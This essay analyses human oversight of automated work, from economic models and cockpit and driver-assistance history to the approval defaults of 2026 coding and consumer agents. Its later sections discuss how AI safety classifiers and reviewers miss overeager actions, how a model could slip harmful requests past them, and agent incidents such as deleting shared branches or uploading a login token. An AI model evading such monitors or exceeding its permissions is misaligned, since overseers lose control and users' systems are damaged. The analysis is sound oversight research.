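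Suppose a clerk decides 2.5 claims an hour by hand. A tool that yields two claims per hour of her supervision is no use to her, however fast it runs. One that yields five may be worth using, but only if it does work she needs more of. If her main difficulty is reaching claimants by telephone, more draft decisions won't help much. Koren and colleagues find that a worker typically starts using a tool at one level of capability and spends all her time supervising it only at a higher one. The range in between, where she still does part of the work herself, is wider in jobs with rigid requirements, such as medicine and law, and narrower where tasks can easily replace one another. Just above the level at which she starts using a tool, a small improvement in capability greatly widens the range of tools worth using, so adoption may rise suddenly.

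A developer can raise output per hour of supervision by improving the tool or by requiring less of the worker's attention, for instance with fewer approval prompts. Both count as the same gain in this model, because it doesn't include errors that workers would miss if they spent less time checking.

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) does include errors, and shows how checking them affects staffing. If AI handles a share r of the tasks, the labour a firm needs, compared with having people do everything, is:

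```
(1 − r) + r × (v + h × w)
```

Here h is the share of AI-completed tasks that turn out wrong, v is the time to check one task, and w is the time to redo one, with both times measured as fractions of the time a person takes to do an ordinary task. Suppose the insurer's ten-clerk desk gives 80% of its claims to an AI, checking a claim takes a quarter as long as deciding it, and one AI-decided claim in ten needs redoing in full. The desk then needs 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.35, or 48% of its former labour. That is equivalent to 4.8 clerks, 2.8 of them checking and correcting the AI's work. At $60,000 a clerk, the insurer could save about $168,000 a year by giving up this oversight. The formula assumes that the checks catch every error.

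Restricting AI to an assisting role also lowers total output in the model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023), which compares AI that can only advise people with AI that can also do the work alone. In the model, workers handle routine problems, and more knowledgeable people help when the workers get stuck. The most knowledgeable people benefit most when AI can act alone, since they can use it for routine work. The least knowledgeable gain most from advice-only AI, because it helps them without competing for their jobs. When the autonomous AI is only about as capable as the routine workers, some of those workers move into handling exceptions, much like the claims clerks who see only what the agent refers to them. However, the model doesn't include errors like the 20 wrong decisions that the agent never referred.

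### Joining steps removes the checks between them

A firm can save supervision time by reviewing several steps of AI work at once. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have the AI do it and review the result. In an *AI chain*, the AI does several steps in a row and a person reviews only the output of the last one.

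Joining automated steps therefore does remove the checks between them, but by definition: Demirer and colleagues assume it at the outset. What they derive is when a firm would want to do this. The expected human time for a chain is the time for one attempt, including the review at the end, divided by the chance that every step succeeds:

```
expected time = t / (q₁ × q₂ × ... × qₙ)
```

Suppose a clerk can read a claim file in three minutes. Prompting the AI for a summary and checking it also takes three minutes, but the AI succeeds only 90% of the time, so with repeats the average is 3.3 minutes and she is better off reading the file herself. Drafting the decision with AI, under the same assumptions, takes another 3.3 minutes, for a total of 6.3. But if the AI reads the file and drafts the decision in one chain, and she checks only the decision, the average is 3 / (0.9 × 0.9), or 3.7 minutes.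 The firm therefore hands the reading to the AI, even though the clerk does that step faster, because chaining the two steps removes a human checkpoint.

In the example, the chain is faster once the AI reads correctly only about 53% of the time. An improvement from 50% to 55% would therefore end the clerk's reading of files, while one from 30% to 50% would change nothing. Demirer and colleagues expect such jumps in general, with firms reorganising when the AI crosses a threshold. In a longer process, several human checkpoints could disappear at once.

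The order of the steps also affects how long the work takes and how often a person is involved. In one of their examples, half the steps are easy for AI, and it nearly always fails at the other half. A person needs five units of time to do any step by hand and one to manage an AI attempt. If ten steps alternate between easy and hard, the best division of work between the person and the AI takes 30 units and involves the person in every step. If the five easy steps come first, the AI can do them in one chain, so the work takes 26 units and involves the person at only six points.

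These savings depend on the final review catching a failure at any step in the chain, so that the AI can retry until it succeeds. But a decision letter can read well even when the AI has misread the file. If the clerk could spot bad drafting but not a misread file, about 10% of the decisions she approved would be based on one. The model includes the time saved by dropping the earlier check but not these errors.

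Demirer and colleagues tested the model on the tasks listed for US occupations. They used Handa and colleagues' records of what people do with Claude, and had a GPT model generate the order of the steps. The steps AI performed tended to come in consecutive blocks, and AI was more likely to perform a given step in occupations where it also performed the neighbouring ones. This supports the prediction that automated steps cluster, but it can't confirm that people stopped checking within the clusters.

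### Buyers, users and everyone else

In Caro-Burnett's model, the same user pays for the product, operates it and bears the losses from its errors. At an insurer, three different parties may fill these roles. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) separates the worker from her employer. The worker decides whether to delegate and how hard to check, while the employer cares more about success and less about her effort than she does.

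In Huang and colleagues' default example, a worker gets a task right 75% of the time. Success is worth 14 more than failure to her and 26 more to her employer, which gives her effort only 30% of the weight she does. Suppose she is poor at spotting AI errors and values the effort of doing the task at 1. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, delegating without checking would lose her 14 × 0.10, or 1.4, so she does the work herself. If a better AI succeeds 70% of the time, she would lose only 0.7, so she delegates. Her employer then loses 26 × 0.05, or 1.3, and gains only 0.3 from her reduced effort. The better AI leaves the employer worse off by 1.0, even though the worker acted sensibly and nobody misjudged the technology. The loss disappears once the AI is almost as accurate as she is, so the danger is greatest for tasks where people still do better. Huang and colleagues find that paying workers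 for visible checking can reduce the problem.

Caro-Burnett's provider takes harm to people outside the firm into account only if the law makes it pay for that harm. Expected liability can be part of the cost of offering autonomy, so stricter liability would tend to lower the ceiling on autonomy. A formula in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests how large the effect could be. It compares the cost of reviewing an agent's actions with the expected harm from unreviewed ones, which grows as errors build on each other. When the harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, the cheapest policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. When the harm is 80% of that cost, the cheapest policy leaves 8% unreviewed. A firm that pays for less than half of the harm it causes could therefore skip most reviews when the efficient policy is to review nearly everything. The formula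 is conceptual and was not estimated from data. *Delegation Rights* (2026) also counts costs to third parties, such as fraud and leaks of private data, but its model has no human reviewer, and only investment by the agent's developer reduces those costs.

The models also largely omit fatigue. Huang and colleagues extend theirs to limit a worker's time and attention, which can make thorough checking impossible, but they treat each task separately, so the hundredth review of the day is as careful as the first. In Caro-Burnett's model, approval controls make the interface richer no matter how often they interrupt. Suppose fatigue reduced the effective value of I from 2 to 1 in the earlier example, and the user didn't notice. She would delegate expecting to gain 0.11, but with full autonomy she would lose 0.19.

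## Historical cases: machine tools, cockpits and driver assistance

The formal models describe what a provider would choose, while the histories of machine tools, airliners and cars show what happened after designers made their choices, in some cases over the following decades. In all three, engineers could divide the work between person and machine in more than one way, and adopters didn't always follow the division the designers intended.

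### Machine tools: who writes the program

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal to shape. In the 1940s a skilled machinist read the drawing, chose the speed and depth of each cut, and stopped the machine if something sounded wrong. To run without him, the machine needed instructions that motors could follow, and engineers found two ways to produce them.

The historian David Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* traces *record-playback*, a method of automating machine tools, to General Electric, which developed it at Schenectady, New York, in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded his movements, then repeated them to make copies. With *numerical control*, nobody had to make a first part by hand. A programmer described the shape mathematically, and the system converted the description into commands for the cutting tool.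 The programmer could work in an office and didn't have to be a machinist.

Record-playback would have kept a machinist's judgement in the recording of the instructions, but not in every cut. If a shop needed 500 identical brackets, the machinist would judge each cut on the first, and the machine would repeat his movements for the other 499, perhaps with someone less skilled standing by. Several machines could run from the same recording, so this design also threatened jobs. But the instructions came from a person who had just seen them work on real metal and could be asked to record them again. With numerical control, the person at the machine might spot a bad instruction and have neither the means nor the permission to change it.

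The US Air Force paid for the second design. Between 1949 and 1959 it worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on numerical control, and the military spent $62 million on development alone. The early machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms. Noble attributes these problems partly to engineers who assumed the software would be trivial because they didn't realise how much unwritten knowledge machinists had. Large aircraft contractors could adopt the machines anyway, since the Air Force was their main customer and bore much of the cost.

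According to Rough Type's *The politics of programming*, General Electric and Westinghouse rushed to adopt numerical control, partly because of excitement about digital computers, and never gave a rival system called Specialmatic a chance.

Noble makes two claims about why this happened. The first is that machines reflect the ideology and social power of the people who choose the design. In his account, managers favoured numerical control because it moved decisions about the work from unionised machinists to an office that managers controlled. The second is that struggles on the shop floor determine how firms use a machine. This claim gets less attention, but it limits the first, because a machine's design can't determine who controls the work if workers and managers settle its use between them.

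One objection is that aircraft makers needed numerical control because some of their parts have curved surfaces that require the tool to move along several axes at once. A machinist can hardly make such a part by turning handwheels, so record playback would have nothing to record. Orange Pill Wiki's *Record Playback* reports this objection and the reply that prototypes had overcome the limits and that many parts made by numerical control were never that complex. The wiki names no critics and is a weak source for the engineering claims on either side. The two explanations are compatible. The Air Force may have needed numerical control for difficult parts, while managers elsewhere may have liked it for simple ones because it gave them control.

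In an exchange in *The New York Review of Books*, Kuttner and the journalist James Fallows questioned whether automation necessarily deskills workers. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, accepted that aerospace plants had separated programming from cutting, but wrote that they held fewer than 10% of the numerically controlled machines in use. He wrote that the typical owner was a job shop, a small firm that makes parts to order, and that the technology there was "the opposite of deskilling". Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book *Forces of Production*, praised its history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably strips workers of skill.

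Kuttner's letter is limited evidence, since he was only one owner and had a business to defend. But the machines did change in the direction he described. Later controls had a small built-in computer that let machinists write or correct programs at the machine, and programming returned to the shop floor wherever the firm allowed it. In the mid-1950s, according to Hamilton (1997), alarmists had predicted a massive loss of skill and enthusiasts had predicted a new age of prosperity. The effect on workers seems to have depended a good deal on whether they worked in a large aircraft plant or a small shop.

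The machine-tool case is fairly good evidence that a rich buyer can determine which design gets developed. It is much weaker evidence that the design then determined who did the thinking, because firms using the same technology divided that work in opposite ways. We also can't know what would have happened if $62 million had been spent on record-playback in the 1950s.

### Cockpits: removing the flight engineer

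Many early jet airliners carried two pilots and a flight engineer, who monitored the engines, fuel and electrical systems from a separate panel. Designers could eliminate the engineer's position by automating some of that work and putting the remaining controls within the pilots' reach. The DC-9 and BAC-111 entered US service with two-person crews in the mid-1960s, and the Boeing 737 followed.

United Airlines flew the 737 with a larger crew than its designers intended. It received its first 737 in February 1968 and flew the type with three people until 1981 because the pilots' unions opposed the smaller crew, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. For 13 years, an organised workforce kept a human checkpoint that the aircraft's design had made unnecessary.

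The dispute reached its peak over the DC-9-80, a longer version of the DC-9 that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified for two pilots in August 1980. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981), the government averted a walkout by agreeing with the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) to appoint a presidential task force. Boeing was by then developing the 757 and 767, also for two pilots, so the decision would affect a generation of airliners.

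McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, set out the arguments for and against a third crew member. The unions argued that two pilots could have too little attention to spare in busy airspace, that automated systems were less reliable than manufacturers claimed and sometimes added work, and that a third pair of eyes helped to prevent collisions. Manufacturers and airlines replied that an underemployed third person could get bored and distract the others. They thought distraction should be reduced by keeping irrelevant calls and cabin problems out of the cockpit. Both sides had money at stake, but the task force thought both were sincere about safety. It also noted that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

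The task force compiled 230 accidents involving US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. It counted 74 as crew-related, meaning that investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
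| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The large gap in the first row is misleading, since most of it comes from passengers injured by turbulence on Boeing 747s, which a smaller crew would not have prevented. The crew-related rates are lower for two-person crews per departure, but lower for three-person crews per hour of flight. Two-person crews mostly flew shorter routes, so they spent less time in the air between takeoff and landing, when most accidents happen. McLucas and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the rate per departure, where the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

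Other records pointed both ways:

- Three-person crews reported 25.17 near mid-air collisions per million departures, against 15.09 for two-person crews. The reports were voluntary, so a third pair of eyes may simply have seen more of them.
- When three-person crews reported a conflict that they had noticed in time to avoid, the third member had seen the other aircraft first in 37% of cases.
- Two-person crews probably reported straying from their assigned altitude more often, though the analysts had to infer the crew size in many of those reports.
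- Two-person crews had five relevant mid-air collisions between 1967 and 1979 and three-person crews had six, which is too few to support a comparison.

The task force concluded that the two groups had "statistically indistinguishable safety records" and that a third crew member on the DC-9-80 "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It also judged that two-person crews were at least as safe, a stronger claim than the accident figures support. The published rates imply that only about 23 of the 74 crew-related accidents involved two-person crews. With so few accidents, the data are compatible with two-person crews having a crew-related accident rate per departure about half that of three-person crews, or nearly 40% higher.

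The aircraft also differed in size, age and routes, so the best comparison is within the 737, which some airlines flew with two people and others with three. That comparison showed no significant difference either. However, three-person 737 flights made up only about a tenth of departures by twin-engine jets in the late 1970s, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

The case is fairly clear evidence that removing a human checkpoint need not reduce safety. A large loss of safety would probably have shown up in more than 19 million departures by two-person crews, and it didn't. The aircraft now did much of the engineer's work, and the two remaining crew members could check each other. The manufacturer also had to demonstrate to the FAA, before any airline carried passengers, that two pilots could handle the workload. McLucas and colleagues wanted that process strengthened for the next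 generation of aircraft, with airline pilots on the certification teams and more FAA staff who understood software.

None of this shows that going from two pilots to one would be equally harmless. ALPA, the union that fought for a third crew member, now opposes flying with a single pilot. *Aviation's Safeguard*, which it published, calls two well-trained, rested pilots the most important safety feature on an airliner. ALPA has an interest in pilots' jobs, as it had in 1981, but others share its doubts. Werfelman (2018) reports that NASA researchers compared several crew arrangements, including a single pilot, and found that human pilots were still critical when something out of the ordinary happened. Without a second pilot to catch mistakes, the only check on the pilot would be the machine.

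### Driver assistance: how a car checks its driver

Cars with *partial automation*, which engineers call Level 2, steer and control their own speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Their designers kept the human checkpoint but removed most of the activity that used to keep the driver alert. Whether the checkpoint works depends partly on how the car monitors the driver's attention.

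The older method uses a sensor in the steering column to detect turning force, or torque, from the driver's hands. If the sensor detects none for a while, the car issues a reminder. This method is cheap, but it doesn't track the driver's eyes, so a driver can avoid the reminder while reading a message. The newer method uses a camera pointed at the driver's face to estimate where the driver is looking, which also lets a manufacturer offer hands-free driving.

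The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, and MIT's AgeLab studied how drivers use such systems. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes one study in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, relied at the time on steering-wheel torque alone to monitor drivers. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 warnings, about half of them while at least one hand was on the wheel.

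From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how to make the reminder stop, but in the seconds around each one they looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things more often than before. Counting only escalated warnings would make them seem to have become more careful.

Everyone in that study used Autopilot, and the researchers had no manual driving to compare it with. In the companion study, 29 people in three groups drove a Volvo S90 with a system called Pilot Assist for four weeks, and the researchers compared each group's behaviour with the system on and off. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more with the system on. The third group drove after Volvo had updated the lane-centring and the attention reminders, and its drivers were distracted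 more than 30% of the time they used the system. The researchers had also changed how they recruited people, so they couldn't tell whether the updates had made any difference.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier study in which drivers showed signs of disengagement more than twice as often after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. Together, these studies are reasonable evidence that partial automation reduces attention. However, drivers chose when to switch it on and may have done so on easy stretches of road, where they would have been more relaxed anyway. None of the studies randomly assigned people to steering-wheel sensing or eye tracking, so they don't measure how much the choice between the two matters.

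### The Autopilot recall

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Tesla's Autopilot was in use. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path in 211 of them, and 14 people died. For 109 of these crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes and for more than ten seconds in 19. Where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, 82% of drivers had not braked or had braked less than a second before impact.

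These drivers had met Tesla's own test of engagement. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a weak check on the driver with a system that would operate almost anywhere. Autopilot's design also discouraged drivers from helping to steer. If a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, while competing systems paused and resumed. The name "Autopilot" also suggested that nobody had to drive, whereas rivals used words like "assist".

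Crashes are a poor sample for judging how often drivers are inattentive, because attentive drivers who brake in time don't appear in the data. NHTSA also couldn't calculate a reliable crash rate, because the automatic reports Tesla receives are mostly of crashes severe enough to trigger airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes that police record. The investigation is therefore strong evidence of how one safeguard failed, but it provides no evidence on whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall.

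In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles, nearly all of its cars on US roads. In its filing, as quoted by NHTSA, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla sent the cars an over-the-air software update with more prominent alerts and stricter controls. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another the same day to examine whether the update worked.

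Tesla had also used software to allow less frequent checks on drivers. During the original investigation, NHTSA learned that Tesla had introduced a configuration that let drivers go for extended periods without a prompt to touch the wheel. The agency wrote to Tesla that more drivers might try to activate the configuration now that the public knew about it.

### Eye tracking and its limits

Eye tracking addresses the torque sensor's main weakness, but two fatal crashes in 2024 exposed weaknesses in eye tracking too. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E driving hands-free at night under BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't make rules, reconstructed them in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

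In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford hit a stationary car at about 75 miles an hour and killed the other driver. The Ford's driver had spent four of the five seconds before the crash looking at his car's central screen. He glanced at the road three times, never for longer than 0.4 seconds, and each glance reset the timer that would have triggered an alert.

In Philadelphia, the system recorded that the driver was looking through the windshield for the last five seconds before the crash. She was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position in a similar car, the camera consistently classed a look at the phone as a look at the road. Two people died in the vehicles she hit. The NTSB also blamed alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and a speed about 27 miles an hour over the limit, so better eye tracking alone might not have prevented the deaths.

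Europe's car-safety rating programme, Euro NCAP, uses a stricter test for its top ratings. A car must detect when the driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. In San Antonio the driver looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, enough to count as inattentive under that test. But he had already received an alert eight seconds before the crash and one 21 seconds before that. A better sensor would have identified his inattention more reliably, but it couldn't have guaranteed that he would respond. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, which is one of the "ironies of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983.

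The NTSB still regards Ford's combination of a camera and a torque sensor as better than a torque sensor alone. Comparing the two companies' crash counts would not show whether it is, because the companies learn of crashes in different ways. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents to NHTSA, about 85% of all reported incidents, largely because its cars send crash data automatically. Ford learned about one of the two fatal crashes from a message board post.

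### Where driver assistance stands in 2026

European rules have required distraction warnings based on the driver's gaze in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. In March 2026 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require systems that add up short glances and distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, criticized hands-free driving in general more bluntly, and *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer* (Funk, 2026) reports the board's view that such systems are convenient but don't improve safety, because people rely on them too much.

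In September 2026 a member of Congress cited 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). He asked whether NHTSA had tested what happens when drivers use hats or sunglasses to defeat the cabin camera. By then NHTSA was also investigating Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system over traffic violations and its performance in poor visibility. That system still requires an attentive driver.

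Dnistran reported in December that Ford's customers had driven a billion hands-free miles (*Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). Ford's next version of the system will handle interchanges and merges under the driver's supervision. Levin describes several carmakers building similar products (*Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*). As these systems handle more of the journey, drivers will have fewer reasons to watch the road.

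Tesla has removed the driver's role from one product, the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. Under US law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and on the same day NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the Cybercab. A Cybercab may prove safer than a car with a dozing supervisor, but if it doesn't, its passengers have no driving controls with which to correct it.

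### How early design locks in a role

All three technologies made some human roles hard to restore. An airline that wanted its flight engineers back would have no panel for them in a cockpit built for two. Even changing to a smaller crew was costly once production had begun. FlightLogic, a podcast site summarising trade reporting, says that Boeing had to rework about 30 767s from three-person to two-person cockpits after the FAA approved the smaller crew. In cars, a software update can make a torque sensor's reminders more insistent, but it can't add a camera to a car that lacks one or a brake pedal to a Cybercab.

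Machine tools were less rigid. Numerical control persisted mostly because the Air Force had invested in it, large firms had built programming departments, and it was subject to the kind of path dependence that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson see among AI developers. Job shops could still combine programming and cutting, and cheap computers later made that easier.

AI software is more like the Autopilot update than a cockpit. A developer can add or remove an approval prompt for every customer overnight, as Anthropic did when it changed the default in Claude Code. That makes a bad design much easier to correct than a cockpit built without a flight engineer's seat. It also means that a customer firm can lose a checkpoint without anyone there deciding to give it up. The FAA examined the two-pilot cockpit before passengers flew in it, whereas NHTSA learned of Tesla's relaxed prompts after they were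 already in customers' cars.

Staffing remains the hard part to reverse. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example cuts its claims desk from ten clerks to two, then discovers that the agent has been refusing valid claims. It can turn approval prompts back on that afternoon, but two clerks can properly decide only about 200 of the week's 1,000 claims. Until the insurer has hired and trained eight more people, it must process claims more slowly, leave most of them unchecked, or have the two clerks approve 800 decisions they haven't had time to read.

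## Inspection of products: defaults, permissions, pricing and legal duties

A product's current settings are evidence of its developer's choices, and anyone can read them in the manuals. Caro-Burnett scored 35 configurations this way, but a single score for each doesn't show which stages of the work a person can still influence.

### Where five agents stop for a person

Claude Code used to ask its user for approval before most actions. By late November 2026, according to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor started in *auto mode* on every plan. In this mode a second model, the *classifier*, reviews actions in the user's place. Reading files and editing files in the project folder mostly need no review by either the classifier or the user.

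OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, depends more on a *sandbox*, a restricted area that the operating system enforces. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described defaults that let Codex edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but gave it no network access. Codex asked a person before working outside the folder or using the network. In September, OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") still recommended this setup for most tasks.

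GitHub, which Microsoft owns, placed human approval near the end of the work. At its launch in May 2025, the Copilot coding agent wrote code in the background on its own branch, a separate copy of the project, and then opened a request to merge the changes. The person who assigned the task could not approve the result. Automated build and test workflows also needed a person's permission to run.

Dots, OpenAI's consumer agents, work continuously. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling, travel and budgeting among their tasks. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer, and the user gives it goals and sets what it may do on its own. OpenAI also runs a separate check before a dot acts. Since December 2, a dot can log in to websites with saved passwords once its user approves.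 Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) says the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, so one approval can cover many visits.

The French developer Mistral makes the most conventional choice. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, the company's Work agent stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system.

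| Product | Needs a person's approval by default | Can run unattended | Record of the work | Who can change the settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (November 2026) | The first read outside the project folder; some connected tools; actions after repeated blocks | Most other actions, if the classifier allows them | Session transcripts and a list of recently blocked actions | Users, within limits that administrators set |
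| Codex (June–September 2026) | Leaving the project folder or using the network | Edits and commands inside the folder | Detailed event logs, off until someone enables them | Users, within limits that administrators set |
| Copilot coding agent (at launch, May 2025) | Running build and test workflows; merging under a team's review rules | Writing code on its own branch | Session logs and the history of code changes | Repository owners and administrators |
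| Dots (December 2026) | Logging in with a saved password | Continuing work within the user's limits, subject to an automated check | A view of the work for the user | Users |
| Mistral Work | Any change in an outside system | Steps that change nothing outside | Plans, reasoning and tool use, shown live | Users and administrators |

Codex's event logs record whether each permission came from a person or a configuration setting, which a firm would need to know to audit its own oversight. The logs are off by default, and without them the firm has no central record of this. In OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent, browsing history and screenshots stayed in the conversation until the user deleted them, according to OpenAI's help pages. An employer trying to reconstruct a mistake would depend on the employee having kept the evidence.

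The person who chooses an agent's approval settings may also differ from the person who uses it. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes agents that employees build for colleagues. By default, these agents need human approval for any action that changes data, but the agent's author can configure this requirement. A claims clerk might therefore use an agent with approval settings that someone in another department chose.

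### Claude Code: from approval prompts to a classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts while it still asked for approval by default. Most of the requests were probably harmless, but Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and one that tried to alter the structure of a live database.

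Users who tired of permission prompts could run the agent in a sandbox, which took effort to maintain, or skip permission checks altogether. Anthropic built auto mode as a middle option. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the mode began as an optional research preview that administrators could disable.

Auto mode automatically allows actions that can't change anything, such as searching files. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. The classifier evaluates all other actions, including most system commands and anything that reaches the internet. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. A separate filter scans incoming web pages and files for planted instructions.

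The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower stage reasons about what the filter flagged. Anthropic tested both on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
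| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An agent's action is *overeager* when it is meant to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage cut wrongful blocks from about 850 to 40 in the sample of 10,000, but the system missed more than twice as many overeager actions. Anthropic could have kept the stricter filter but chose to interrupt users less, partly because people who are interrupted too often may give up on safeguards entirely.

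The 17% figure is rough because it represents about nine misses out of 52, a sample small enough to be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude anything nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

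Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for users who previously ran the agent without permission checks. For users who read every request carefully, Anthropic calls it "arguably a regression", because the mode replaces their judgement with that of a classifier that sometimes errs. Anthropic also describes auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

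By August Anthropic was making the stronger claim that auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure it tested. Its main evidence was a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic adds that the testers caught only six commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the catch rate to 89.6%, but would have kept all the prompts.

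The study is good evidence that a classifier outperforms an inattentive approver, but weaker evidence that it would outperform an engineer protecting her own database. The testers worked in an artificial environment on somebody else's code, and a wrong approval had no consequences for them. Each tester also saw only one planted danger among routine requests, a setup unlikely to hold anyone's full attention.

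Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work, so the selection problem applies here too.

A third test measured resistance to hidden instructions in web pages and files. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Nearly all of this resistance came from the models themselves, since only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the extra safeguards. A buyer who compared only auto mode with an older product could easily credit the design with an improvement that came from the model.

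Auto mode also weakens the pauses that Claude initiates, by nudging it to keep working without asking clarifying questions unless the user's request or instructions depend on them. But by default, the classifier blocks Claude from merging a code change that no human has approved, or from approving its own. A firm can also require a person's permission before the agent sends code to a shared repository, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the permission prompts return.

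The user can also set limits in ordinary language, for example by telling Claude to wait for her review before it releases anything. The classifier treats this as a reason to block the release. But it rereads the conversation each time, so the limit may be lost if the software drops the message when condensing a long session to save space. This is an awkward weakness because Anthropic promotes the mode for longer runs, which are the most likely to need condensing. Only a written rule in the settings gives a firm guarantee.

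### OpenAI kept the person as the default

OpenAI had built much the same thing by April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a separate Codex agent that decides whether an action may go outside the sandbox. In their illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer agent approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex then finds a safer route in four cases and asks the user in three. Under manual approval, the user would have received all 720 requests.

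On synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of the main types of attack by planted instructions. These figures don't show that it is better than Anthropic's classifier, because the two companies built different tests. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people and AI systems trying to break the reviewer misled it into approving commands. A model that hid its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

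In April, more than half of the usage of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI already ran with automatic review, and OpenAI has published internal settings that turn it on and limit network access. For customers, a person was still the default reviewer in the September documentation. Desktop app users had to enable automatic review before they could select it, and an organisation could prohibit it.

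Both developers therefore had a working substitute for the human approver, but only Anthropic made it the default. Capability alone doesn't explain that difference. Anthropic's customers may have wanted fewer interruptions than OpenAI's did, or Codex's sandbox may have made its approval prompts rare enough to tolerate. Either way, each company chose a default, and that choice applied to users who never opened the settings.

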